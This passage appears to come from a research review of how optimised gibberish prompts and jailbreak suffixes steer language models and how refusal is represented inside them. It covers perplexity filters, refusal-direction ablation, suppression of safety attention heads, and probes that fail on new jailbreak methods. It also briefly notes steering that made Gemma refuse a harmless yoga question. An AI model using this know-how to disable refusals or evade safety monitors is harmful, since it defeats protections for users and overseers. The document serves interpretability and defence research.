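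The twins also transferred between models. The researchers gave other models 100 twins made on Vicuna 7B, and GPT-4 rated whether each reply answered the original prompt. Vicuna got the top rating on 71 twins, Gemini Pro on 75, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku, the worst, on 36. All these models date from 2023 and 2024. The twins had started from GPT-4's readable guesses and often kept the main words of those guesses, which any competent model could pick up, so the result doesn't show that pure gibberish transfers.

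A second test used twins built from arbitrary tokens in Pythia, a family of models that differ only in size. Twins made on the smallest model had an average divergence of 13 on that model and 28 on the largest one tested. Twins made on the largest model transferred without loss, with an average divergence of 20 on that model and 18 on the smallest.

### Which tokens do the work

Many evil twins contain a few relevant words surrounded by gibberish, but the gibberish also affects the model's replies. Melamed and colleagues tested this by replacing single tokens, in each of the first six positions, with a placeholder for "unknown". Replacing a token generally changed the replies more in a twin than in an ordinary prompt, and in several models very few tokens had no effect.

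*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) found instead that some tokens in these strings are unnecessary. The researchers took sentence fragments from Wikipedia, let a model continue them, and searched for ten-token strings that led to exactly the same continuation. They found 208 such strings for their main model, Pythia 6.9B. They then deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. Almost three quarters of the strings could lose at least one token, and about a fifth of all tokens were removable. Digits, punctuation and code fragments made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of those that had to stay. The search has to fill all ten positions, so some unnecessary tokens are to be expected.

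Next, they tried the 10,000 most frequent tokens as substitutes for each remaining token. Some tokens, which they call fillers, had hundreds of unrelated substitutes but couldn't be deleted. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". In one string, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. The four researchers also looked at the continuations and marked the tokens that seemed important to them. Those tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others, so people can partly explain a string once they know what it does.

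Removing the last token almost always stopped the string from working, and hardly any substitute worked in its place. Most neighbouring pairs of tokens inside the strings never occur in the Pile, the large text collection used to train Pythia, but the pair formed by the string's last token and the first token of the continuation is about as common as pairs in natural text.

Ordinary prompts behaved similarly. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia fragments without changing the continuation, and the last token again mattered most. This suggests that the search exploits the way models process any text, rather than a mechanism specific to unreadable strings.

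Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, extended the analysis to 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on children's stories with whole words as tokens, so that they could read the results more easily. They defined the influence of token $i$ as the divergence that results from deleting it:

$$s_i = d_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{-i})$$

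One token usually had much more influence than the others. In a string for the story model, deleting the final full stop gave a score of 16.2, while the next two most influential tokens scored 2.8 and 0.7. In the natural sentence that this string imitated, the full stop scored 14.8 and the next two tokens 7.7 and 2.1. Nouns were the most common type of token at every level of influence except the top rank in models without chat training, where punctuation was most common.

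The tokens in these strings were also rarer in the training text than those in natural prompts, which rely heavily on a few very common words. The difference shows in normalised entropy, the entropy of the token frequencies divided by its maximum, which is 1 if every token is equally common. For Pythia, it was 0.93 in the optimised prompts and 0.80 in the natural ones. For the story model, it was 0.90 and 0.71 respectively.

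Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens may be under-trained and so give the search a stronger signal. That may be true, but chance alone would produce much of the same pattern. Most tokens in a vocabulary are rare in text, so tokens picked at random from it would also be mostly rare and evenly spread. Comparing token frequencies in the search's strings with those in random strings would help separate the two explanations.

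The same study trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on a small number of the models' internal values at the last token. These probes distinguished optimised prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, but probes trained to distinguish natural prompts from randomly generated ones did little better than chance. If this surprising result holds up, the first probes were detecting something other than gibberish. When the researchers set the most distinctive values to zero, performance mostly fell about equally on natural and optimised prompts. So the values can be used to identify an optimised prompt, but they don't seem to be a separate mechanism by which it works.

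*Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) studied suffixes that, unlike the strings above, were jailbreaks, using 50 harmful requests and three chat models. The search learned a weight for each position, with a small penalty for keeping each token, and removed tokens with low weights unless doing so worsened the score. In most cases, more than 83% of the tokens had a high impact. The search removed an average of only 7.5% of a 30-token suffix, although one suffix shrank by 40%, and success rates changed little. Punctuation and function words had the lowest weights.

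### Why the tests disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement between the token tests comes from how each one defines damage. The evil-twins test tried only one substitute, the "unknown" placeholder. Rakotonirina and colleagues later tried 10,000 substitutes and checked whether any left the continuation intact. For 76% of tokens, at least one did. But a token had 303 working substitutes on average, or 3% of those tried, and half of the tokens had 15 or fewer, so an arbitrary replacement would nearly always have changed the continuation in their study too.

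The measurements also differ in sensitivity. KL divergence detects any shift in the probabilities, while an exact continuation changes only when a different token becomes the most probable. If the top token's probability drops from 90% to 60%, the continuation stays the same. But once one token changes, the tokens after it may change too.

This may explain a second disagreement, about word order. Melamed and colleagues found that in the Pythia models, twins were far less sensitive to shuffling than natural prompts, but Rakotonirina and colleagues found that shuffling almost completely destroyed the continuation for both. If a test gives nearly the worst possible result for both kinds of prompt, it can't show which is more sensitive to shuffling.

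Chat training also seems to matter. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 60% of the strings for the base version of OLMo 7B, removing 1.2 tokens on average, but only 27% for the version trained to follow instructions, removing 0.4. This fits the low redundancy that Mu and colleagues found in chat models, though the comparison covers only one pair of models and about a hundred strings for each. Chat training can't be the whole explanation, because the evil-twins test showed the same fragility in Pythia, which has no chat training.

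Punctuation was the most influential kind of token in one study and the least influential in another. A likely reason is where the string sits relative to the model's output. In a base model, the string's last token comes directly before the continuation, so a full stop or comma there largely determines what can follow. In a chat model, the template's closing tokens come between the suffix and the answer, so the end of the suffix doesn't have to lead into the reply. Mu and colleagues also padded their longer suffixes with punctuation at the start of the search, so some of the unimportant marks may be left over from that padding.

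This suggests that an optimised string combines a few tokens that have strong, often understandable effects with many that each contribute a little. The small contributions depend on the rest of the string, because the search chose each swap with the other tokens already in place. That would explain why most replacements do some damage, even though many of the tokens have no meaning a reader could identify.

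### How unlikely the strings are in ordinary text

If optimised strings are so unlike natural text, it should be possible to recognise them without running the target model at all. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested this with one of the simplest language models there is. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, Reddit posts and scientific papers. The probability of a token given the one before it is then

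$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})},$$

where $C$ is the number of occurrences. A small correction keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. For a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, they computed the perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely options. The researchers set the threshold at 38,276 so that 99.9% of ordinary text would fall below it. This is extremely lenient, since a model that had learned nothing and gave all 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of only 32,000.

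Even so, all 95 GCG suffixes in a public collection scored above the threshold. The researchers had used the same 95 to choose the measure and the window length, which biases this result in the filter's favor. But in their main experiments, the filter also cut the success rate of ordinary GCG attacks to nearly zero. Counting sequences of three or more tokens instead of pairs made it harder to separate suffixes from harmless text, because many harmless sequences of that length are also missing from the counts.

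The counts can also show which pairs make a string improbable. Boreiko and colleagues found that effective attacks rely on pairs that are absent from the text or rare in it, including some typical of Reddit or computer code. The harmless strings from Pythia also contained unseen pairs. Rarity isn't strictly necessary, however, because the study also found suffixes that stay below the threshold and still work, though less often.

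A high score also doesn't mean that a string affects a model's behavior. When the researchers translated 300 harmful requests into other languages, the filter rejected 69% of the Finnish versions and 29% of the German ones, but only one of the English originals. The pair counts came from text that was officially English only, so Finnish scored high for reasons unrelated to attacks. Almost all of the $10^{90}$ possible strings would also be rejected, and the pair counts don't distinguish the few that break a model's refusals from the rest.

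How strange the strings are also depends on the model under attack. With a related token-swapping search, the successful strings for Llama 2 7B relied heavily on pairs that never occur in the text. For the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the same search found strings made of much more common pairs, without any filter favoring them. Boreiko and colleagues suspect that Meta had trained the newer model against gibberish attacks. GCG's success rates fit that guess, at 36% on the older model and 10% on the newer one.

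## Whether the strings mean something to the model

A string that is gibberish to people can still control a model, and there are two competing explanations. One is that the string works by accident. The search that produced it moved so far from anything in the training text that the model's response is a side effect of training, like its response to an under-trained token. The other is that the string means something to the model, because its tokens activate things the model learned from ordinary text and uses all the time. Developers might fix an accident by training on more strange text, but if the string works through things the model relies on, removing them could make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

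The dispute began with image classifiers. By changing the pixels of a dog photo too slightly for anyone to notice, an attacker can make a classifier label it a cat. Many researchers blamed quirks of the training sample or the huge number of possible images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that the altered pixels contain real evidence for "cat" that people can't see. With two classes, written as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they call a property $f(x)$ of an image useful if it agrees with the label on average:

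$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

A useful property is non-robust if an attacker's small change $\delta$ can reverse this agreement, so that the average of $\min_\delta\, y f(x+\delta)$ is negative.

To test the idea, they altered each training image until a standard classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled the image with that class. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. A new classifier trained only on these images still got 63.3% of normal test images right on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes, and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had built alterations that fooled one classifier but did not transfer to others and taught a new classifier nothing. At least some adversarial images are therefore accidents. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reported that the invisible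 properties were hardly usable for models that learned from images without labels. Language models also do most of their learning without labels, so the image result may not carry over to them.

### Scrambled sentences

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, looked for gibberish that preserves the meaning of a known sentence. For a sentence $S$, their search looks for the string $x$ from which several models can best recover it:

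$$S' = \arg\max_x \sum_{M}\sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

Here $M$ ranges over the models guiding the search (7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and Vicuna), and $t$ over tasks such as translating the string into ordinary language. The program swaps tokens much as GCG does, starting from the sentence's own words in shuffled order with exclamation marks inserted. For a maths problem about starfish arms, the final string still contained most of the original words and all the numbers, scattered among code fragments and pieces of German. When asked to translate such strings back, models reproduced the original exactly for 56% of short factual statements and 66% of maths problems.

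Duan and colleagues then gave models the scrambled text and asked questions about it in plain English. They used 100 statements about invented companies and people, so that the models couldn't know the answers from training, and 100 easy school maths problems. For comparison, they also tested the shuffled text from which the search had started. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: after search | Maths: original | Maths: shuffled | Maths: after search |
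|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 89 | 55 | 93 | 85 | 20 | 42 |
| Vicuna 7B | 96 | 40 | 86 | 63 | 12 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |

The last five models played no part in the search, but they still did much better on the strings it found than on shuffled text. The row for Llama 3 8B is misleading because it shows only a small drop on the maths problems, from 58% to 50%. When the model received the text in one turn and the question in the next, it scored 77% on the originals and 40% on the scrambled versions.

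Much of the content in these strings is the original words. When Duan and colleagues kept those words out of the search, the results became much worse. They also marked the factual answers by looking for keywords, so a model could be marked correct for picking a company's name out of the string. The maths problems are a better test, because the model has to work out which number belongs to what. On those, the search raised the average accuracy of the five other models from 27% to 54%, so it must have added something beyond the words, probably clues about how they fit together.

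Another comparison in the study is less convincing. Four models scored between 12% and 25% on maths problems cut down to their 70% most influential tokens, against 41% to 75% on the scrambled strings. But in the starfish example, the shortened version lacks one of the three numbers, so the problem can't be solved.

Measurements inside Llama 3 8B are consistent with the model mostly using the surviving words. Deleting one of these words generally changed the model's final internal state more than deleting one of the added tokens. In the examples shown, the internal state for a scrambled text also moved closer to the state for the original once the model had processed the question. The question therefore helps determine what the string means to the model, and the same string might have a different effect before an unrelated request.

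Duan and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the one with relabelled images. They took 1,000 carefully written pairs of instructions and answers, shortened the instructions and replaced them with scrambled versions, but left the answers readable. They then trained three base models on these pairs and compared them with copies trained on the readable instructions. With GPT-4o as the judge, the results were close to a tie. The models trained on scrambled instructions won 49.8% of the comparisons for Llama 3 8B, 47.1% for Gemma 2 9B and 52.2% for Llama 3 70B.

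The control runs make this less surprising. On a mixed set of benchmarks, Gemma scored 60.5% after training on either readable or scrambled instructions, but it also scored 58.2% after training with no instructions, so most of what it learned evidently came from the answers. The evidence that scrambled instructions helped is stronger for Llama 3 70B, which scored 76.0% with readable instructions, 74.8% with scrambled ones and about 63% with random or empty ones.

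These strings are very different from jailbreak suffixes. The search that produced them had to preserve a known sentence, so some of that sentence should survive, whereas a jailbreak suffix has no original to preserve. A fair test would be to have several models translate a suffix into ordinary language and check whether the translation has the same effect on refusals. If it did, the suffix would be a strange way of writing something a person could also have written.

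### One style for every answer

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks. They collected harmless requests and had a model rewrite the answers in one style, either as poems or point by point. For each style, they then searched for a single suffix that would make such answers likely for any request. On Llama 2 7B, each suffix produced answers in its style for about 87% of new harmless requests. On harmful requests, the poem suffix produced no harmful answers, while the point-by-point suffix produced them 68% of the time. Mistral 7B, which refuses less reliably, gave harmful answers to 67% of these requests with the poem suffix and 88% with the point-by-point suffix.

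A suffix can therefore weaken refusals even if the search for it used no harmful text. The point-by-point style seems partly responsible, because further training on harmless answers in that style also weakened refusals, generally far more than training on poems did. This fits the single-character study by Lin and colleagues, in which several models began a numbered list instead of refusing. But Llama 2's result with poems shows that a suffix can have clear content without affecting refusals.

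The style rates are also rather soft. For Mistral's point-by-point answers, GPT-4 recognised the style in 38% and human raters in 89%.

Zhao and colleagues then worked in the other direction, using harmful requests and answers to search for suffixes. They attached these suffixes to harmless questions and looked for features the replies shared. Some suffixes made the answers repetitive or turned them towards computer programming. With one suffix, Llama 2 used bullet points in 78% of its answers to harmless questions and gave harmful answers to 78% of the harmful requests. They suspect that the bullet points came from the examples, since many harmful answers are step-by-step instructions. Their search tried to reproduce whole answers, so it probably picked up the format as well. Ordinary GCG targets only the opening of a reply and may pick up much less.

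They admit that not every suffix gave the answers a recognisable character. When one did, that character didn't always explain the jailbreak. A storytelling suffix worked on 94% of the harmful requests, but the style appeared in fewer than 30% of the harmless answers. Like several of their best examples, that suffix consisted of freely chosen numbers that match no tokens in the vocabulary, so a user couldn't type it into a chat window.

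To measure how strongly a suffix affects the model, they recorded the model's final internal state for a request with the suffix, and correlated it with the states for the request alone and the suffix alone. For the poem suffix on Llama 2, the combined state had a correlation of 0.95 with the state for the harmful request alone, and the model refused. For the point-by-point suffix, the correlation with the suffix alone was 0.78, higher than with the request alone. The suffixes from harmful data dominated the combined state even more. These results support the claim that successful suffixes crowd out the request, but they don't show whether this happens through a meaningful style or in some other way.

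There is no figure yet for how often ordinary jailbreak suffixes have a style. Researchers could take a random sample of suffixes and ask raters to sort the harmless answers by suffix without knowing which suffix produced which answer. They could also instruct the model to avoid a suffix's style and see whether the jailbreak still works.

### Separate pathways

If gibberish works by accident, it might affect a model through different internal routes from ordinary language. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) looked for such routes in two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. Some prompts were written by people, and others were five-token strings found by AutoPrompt, a forerunner of GCG. The smaller model got 43% of the facts right with the strings and the larger one 46%, against about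 29% for both with the human prompts. The comparison favours the strings, because AutoPrompt used up to 1,000 example facts for each type of question to find them.

The researchers then compared which units in the models' MLP layers each prompt activated, including prompts made of free numbers, like the storytelling suffix. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. Human prompts that activated similar units also tended to give the same answers, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.66. Between human prompts and token strings, this correlation was 0.01 in the smaller model and 0.13 in the larger one. A string could therefore lead to the same answer as a normal sentence while activating largely different units.

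Kervadec and colleagues also looked at the words that activate the most distinctive units. Units typical of human prompts responded to words such as "why" and "does", while those typical of the strings responded to programming terms and odd symbols. They tentatively concluded that only natural prompts use a truly linguistic circuit. The evidence is weak because only four units in each model met their definition of typical for the token strings, and in the larger model those units also responded to many regular words.

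Kervadec and colleagues describe the separate pathways as unforeseen side effects of training, but more than lucky accidents. When they ran the same search on untrained copies of OPT-1.3b, the resulting strings had 0% accuracy in nearly all cases, so training must have created whatever makes them work. Some of the distinctive units were also active across different types of question. Later work from the same group weakens the case for a special route, since Rakotonirina and colleagues found that several edits affected gibberish and ordinary prompts in much the same way.

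None of this involved refusals, because the OPT models had no safety training. An equivalent experiment on refusals would use a chat model and two jailbreaks, one gibberish and one readable, that produce the same harmful answer. If switching off the distinctive units stopped only the gibberish jailbreak, that would be good evidence that it works by a separate route.

### Gibberish that produces exact sentences

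Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of two chat models, Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna. For each of 800 target sentences, they used GCG to search for a 20-token prompt that would make the model produce that sentence. In the table, success means that the target sentence appeared word for word in the reply.

| Source of the target sentences | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
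|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences | 81% | 55% |
| Wikipedia | 66% | 40% |
| News headlines | 40% | 29% |
| Corporate emails | 35% | 20% |

The toxic sentences were the easiest to produce, although both models had received some training against harmful output. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that this training may not extend to such strange inputs. But the toxic sentences were also among the most predictable, and predictability strongly affects success. When the targets were random tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. A fair comparison would match toxic and harmless sentences for length and predictability. Getting a model to reproduce an offensive sentence is also a different task from getting it to answer a harmful request.

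Llama 2 assigned the Wikipedia sentences a higher probability after the gibberish than after a plain instruction to repeat them, typically about 55% per token compared with 15%. The plain instruction usually worked better for Vicuna, so the advantage of gibberish is not general.

Several results make the prompts look like accidents. The model assigned them probabilities as low as those of random tokens. Its internal states at the end of the prompt formed a cluster separate from those for natural and random prompts, which is consistent with Melamed and colleagues' success in training probes to recognise optimised prompts. The prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing one token made more than 70% of them fail, and removing the punctuation made 97% fail.

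Other results suggest that the strings carry content related to their targets. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or a similar token, though such words never appeared in the targets. On average, a prompt shared only about two of its 20 tokens with its target, and sharing more did not make success noticeably more likely, so the search wasn't just copying words from the target. Cherepanova and Zou also tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The search succeeded on 36% of 60 sentences about the books, compared with 66% for the original model, which suggests that whether gibberish can make a model produce a sentence depends partly on what the model knows.

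The test counts only the exact sentence as a success, which makes the fragility less decisive as evidence. One prompt was supposed to make Vicuna describe an album called "Moskva" by a Russian pop group. Vicuna described it as the "second and final studio album" of a different Russian band, and the test counted this as a failure. A damaged prompt may likewise lose the exact wording but keep the topic. For jailbreaks, many different replies usually count as success, so the relevant measure is how often a damaged suffix still gets any harmful answer.

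### Strange text with an orderly effect

*Between the Bars*, a 2024 workshop paper, found mixed evidence that jailbreak strings mean something to the model. It compared strings from a GCG-style search with copies in which each token was replaced by its nearest neighbour in the embedding space. Even next to these copies, the jailbreaks were far outside the model's usual range of text. But an algorithm given no labels sorted the model's internal states into two groups that mostly matched the division between jailbreaks and copies. According to reading notes on the paper, adding the average difference between the jailbreak and copy states to the model's internal state made it answer harmful requests without a jailbreak string, and subtracting it made the model behave better.

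The paper concludes that the strings are "bugs" that induce "features". The input is an accident, but it causes a regular change that researchers can describe and control. This fits the other evidence better than either simple view. Kervadec and colleagues found unusual routes to ordinary answers, and Zhao and colleagues found unreadable suffixes that led to recognisable styles. In 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* reported a similar pattern in much smaller systems, with independent searches against safety classifiers converging on the same few interpretable neurons.

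The comparison with close copies is hard to interpret if the copies mostly fail as jailbreaks, because the two groups then differ in their results as well as in their strangeness. The orderly change might be what happens inside a model whenever it is about to comply. Comparing the strings with readable jailbreaks that succeed, and with equally strange strings that fail, would separate the effect of strangeness from that of compliance.

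Work on newer models suggests that whether a prompt needs meaningful content depends on the behaviour it is meant to produce. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, had one model write instructions unrelated to a task, kept those that happened to help another model, and asked for variations on the best. They also ran the search with only gibberish allowed, apart from a little English specifying the answer format. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish and 54.4% with readable but irrelevant prompts. The best standard prompt scored 41.1%. When the goal was to make the model always choose option A, readable prompts succeeded 99.7% of the time and gibberish only 56.7%.

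Batorski and colleagues conclude that gibberish can shift a model's behaviour broadly, but that a very specific result requires coherent language. The broad gains may come largely from the remaining English. Qwen3.5-27B scored a surprisingly low 47% to 83% on school maths with the standard prompts, which suggests that some answers were in a form the marking program couldn't use. The prompts also transferred poorly between tasks. With OLMo 3 7B, a prompt found for a medical multiple-choice exam scored 14% on school maths, while one found for school maths scored 90%, perhaps because the medical prompt led the model to answer with a letter.

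Cherepanova and Zou's results also count against the second half of the conclusion, since their gibberish made models produce whole sentences word for word. Their search could use the model's gradients and needed each prompt to work only once, whereas Batorski and colleagues could use only the model's replies and needed each prompt to work across a whole set of questions. Batorski and colleagues' gibberish may therefore have failed at the specific task because their search was weaker, not because such strings can't do it. They also did not test refusals, and leave open whether irrelevant prompts could serve as jailbreaks.

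## How trigger strings switch off refusal

A jailbreak string, readable or not, has to turn a likely refusal into a likely answer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in the residual stream largely controls this choice in 13 open chat models. That would explain why working strings look so arbitrary, since a string would only have to lower the activation along that direction, and many unrelated strings could do that. Later studies support part of this account, but they also describe jailbreaks that don't fit it.

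### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at the closing tokens of the chat template, just before the answer begins, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B} x(t)$$

Here $H$ is the harmful set, $B$ the harmless set, and $x(t)$ the residual stream for instruction $t$ at one layer and one token position. Each combination of layer and position gives a candidate direction, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

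Dividing $r$ by its length gives $\hat r$, which has length 1. The amount of the refusal direction in a state $x$ is then $\hat r \cdot x$, and subtracting that amount removes it:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 3) for harmful instructions and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Then $r$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with the state (5, 2) has a refusal component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. Subtracting 4.6 $\hat r$ from the state leaves (2.24, −1.68), whose refusal component is zero. Adding $r$ to the harmless average gives (4, 3), the harmful average.

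In the real models, removing the direction at every layer and position sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and unsafe answers became common. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might strain the body. Removing the direction hardly changed scores on most tests of general ability, but scores fell by a few points on TruthfulQA, which includes questions on topics like conspiracy theories and stereotypes.

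This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the direction and watched the behaviour change. But in Llama 2, something other than this direction can also prevent a harmful answer. With the direction removed, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 63% of another set of requests when it had no standing instructions, but to only 4% when it had its default ones. For Qwen 72B, the figures were 79% and 78%. Arditi and colleagues also don't settle what the direction represents. It could be "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal.

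A similar direction exists in very different networks. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) mapped the refusal direction of Mamba, a model without attention, into the residual stream of Mistral. Removing the mapped direction from Mistral gave an attack success rate of 60%, compared with 27% for removing a random direction.

### One quantity, many strings

In the two-number example, one string might shift the harmful request's state by (−9, 1) and another by (1, −6.5). The resulting states, (−4, 3) and (6, −4.5), are far apart, but both have a refusal component of zero. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers at each position, so fixing the refusal component at zero leaves 4,095 other components free to vary. Two strings could therefore look unrelated to a reader and have mostly different effects inside the model, yet still stop the same refusal.

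Arditi and colleagues tested one optimised suffix on Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction remained strong in the model's activations with the random suffixes, but the optimised suffix reduced it to about the level seen with harmless instructions. The optimised suffix also drew the attention of the heads that contribute most to this direction away from the request and towards itself.

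This result fits the account well, but it is a correlation from one suffix on one small model. Ball and colleagues provide some broader support in their work on transfer, where the suffix property most strongly linked to success was the size of the suffix's push away from the refusal direction.

Adding the refusal direction back during a jailbreak would be a poor test of whether its suppression caused the jailbreak, because adding it makes models refuse even harmless questions, such as those about yoga. A better test would restore only what the string had changed.

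### Probes that fail on new methods

If every jailbreak lowered the same quantity, a program trained to recognise successful jailbreaks from some methods should also recognise those from others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 methods applied to 300 harmful requests. (35 × 300 is 10,500, so the total may include the 300 unmodified requests.) They ran the attempts on five open models and trained programs, called probes, to predict success from the residual stream at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything.

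A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the internal values, so it measures position along only one direction. The main nonlinear probe was a tiny neural network with eight hidden units, which can combine several directions. For example, a low value on one direction could raise its predicted chance of success only when the value on another is high.

The probes' accuracy on methods included in the training was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out one at a time. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training, was an exception. Nonlinear probes transferred better between a model's layers, but they also did poorly on unseen methods.

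Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features. That may be true, but differences in the methods' success rates could also explain the result. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%, so a probe could score well partly by identifying which method produced the prompt. Such a probe would fail on a new method even if all the methods worked the same way inside the model.

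They also used the probes to change the models' internal states. Changes guided by the nonlinear probes raised and lowered harmful compliance more reliably than those guided by linear ones, with little effect on general ability. This shows that the nonlinear probes had found features that can affect refusal. But the test used 100 plain harmful requests, so it doesn't show that jailbreaks act on the same features.

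Refusal also involves more than one direction. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that cones of directions can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions were distinct, but steering with them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The study attributes this to a core of shared features, alongside others that shape the style of the refusal. A single quantity may therefore approximate a model's tendency to refuse fairly well, even if several directions can produce refusal.

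### Harmful, but not refused

The comparison that defines the refusal direction does not separate harmfulness from refusal, because the model was likely to refuse the harmful instructions. *Minionese* also describes how Jiachen Zhao and colleagues separated the two in 2025, finding a harmfulness direction in the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

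*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both directions during three types of successful jailbreak. One gives the model a persona that supposedly has no rules, another rewrites the request in more acceptable terms, and the third disguises the request as computer code. The table shows the pattern for Llama 3.1 8B, and the pattern for Qwen 2.5 7B was similar.

| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness, before the answer | Refusal, before the answer | Both directions, during the answer |
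|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewriting | Low | High | High |
| Code | Low | Low | Moderate |

The rewriting attack succeeds while the refusal direction is active. This fits poorly with both the one-quantity account and Chua and colleagues' summary that successful attacks suppress refusal before the answer begins. However, these measurements come from layer 27 of 32, where the direction may no longer determine the answer.

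This pattern could explain why earlier evidence on harmfulness is mixed. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reported that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction in most models. The rewriting and code attacks also lower this signal, but the persona attack does not.

The signals for harm and refusal came back while the model was answering, even when the prompt had suppressed them. Chua and colleagues think they return too late to change the course of the reply.

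These are all correlations. The researchers used them to train the models so that the two directions would rise together on harmful inputs, and the average success rate of four attacks fell to about a fifth of its original level. But the training also rewarded written refusals, so the drop can't be attributed solely to the link between the directions.

They left out optimised suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them. But that analysis covers only one suffix, so it is still unclear which of these patterns a typical suffix would show.

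### Suppressed heads and surviving signals

Yin, Han and Li included optimised suffixes and several readable attack methods in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026). They started from about 10,000 attack samples and kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request and answered the attack. This left 378 pairs for Llama 2 7B and 176 for Llama 3 8B.

For each attention head $h$, they measured its contribution to refusal as

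$$s_h(x) = o_h(x) \cdot r_h,$$

where $o_h(x)$ is the head's output at the end of the instruction and $r_h$ is the refusal direction, traced back through the network to that head. In Llama 3, 21 heads contributed to refusal on plain harmful requests but much less under attack. Most were in the first few layers. Another 17, mainly in the middle layers, contributed even more under attack. The words of the original request affected both groups about equally. The tokens added by the attack made the difference, pushing the early heads down by about 1.5 standard deviations and the middle ones up by about as much.

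Yin and colleagues then artificially suppressed the early heads while the models processed plain harmful requests. Suppressing just eight heads raised the rate of harmful answers from about 0% to 95% in Llama 3 and 82% in Llama 2. Suppressing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4% and 10%, respectively. Suppressing the right few heads is therefore enough to stop refusal. The experiment doesn't show whether real attacks depend on suppressing these heads, and Yin and colleagues don't claim that they all do. One way to test this would be to restore the heads during a successful jailbreak and check whether refusal returns.

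*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) had already reported that jailbreaks reduce the combined influence of the eight most important safety heads in Llama 2, but the finding was only correlational.

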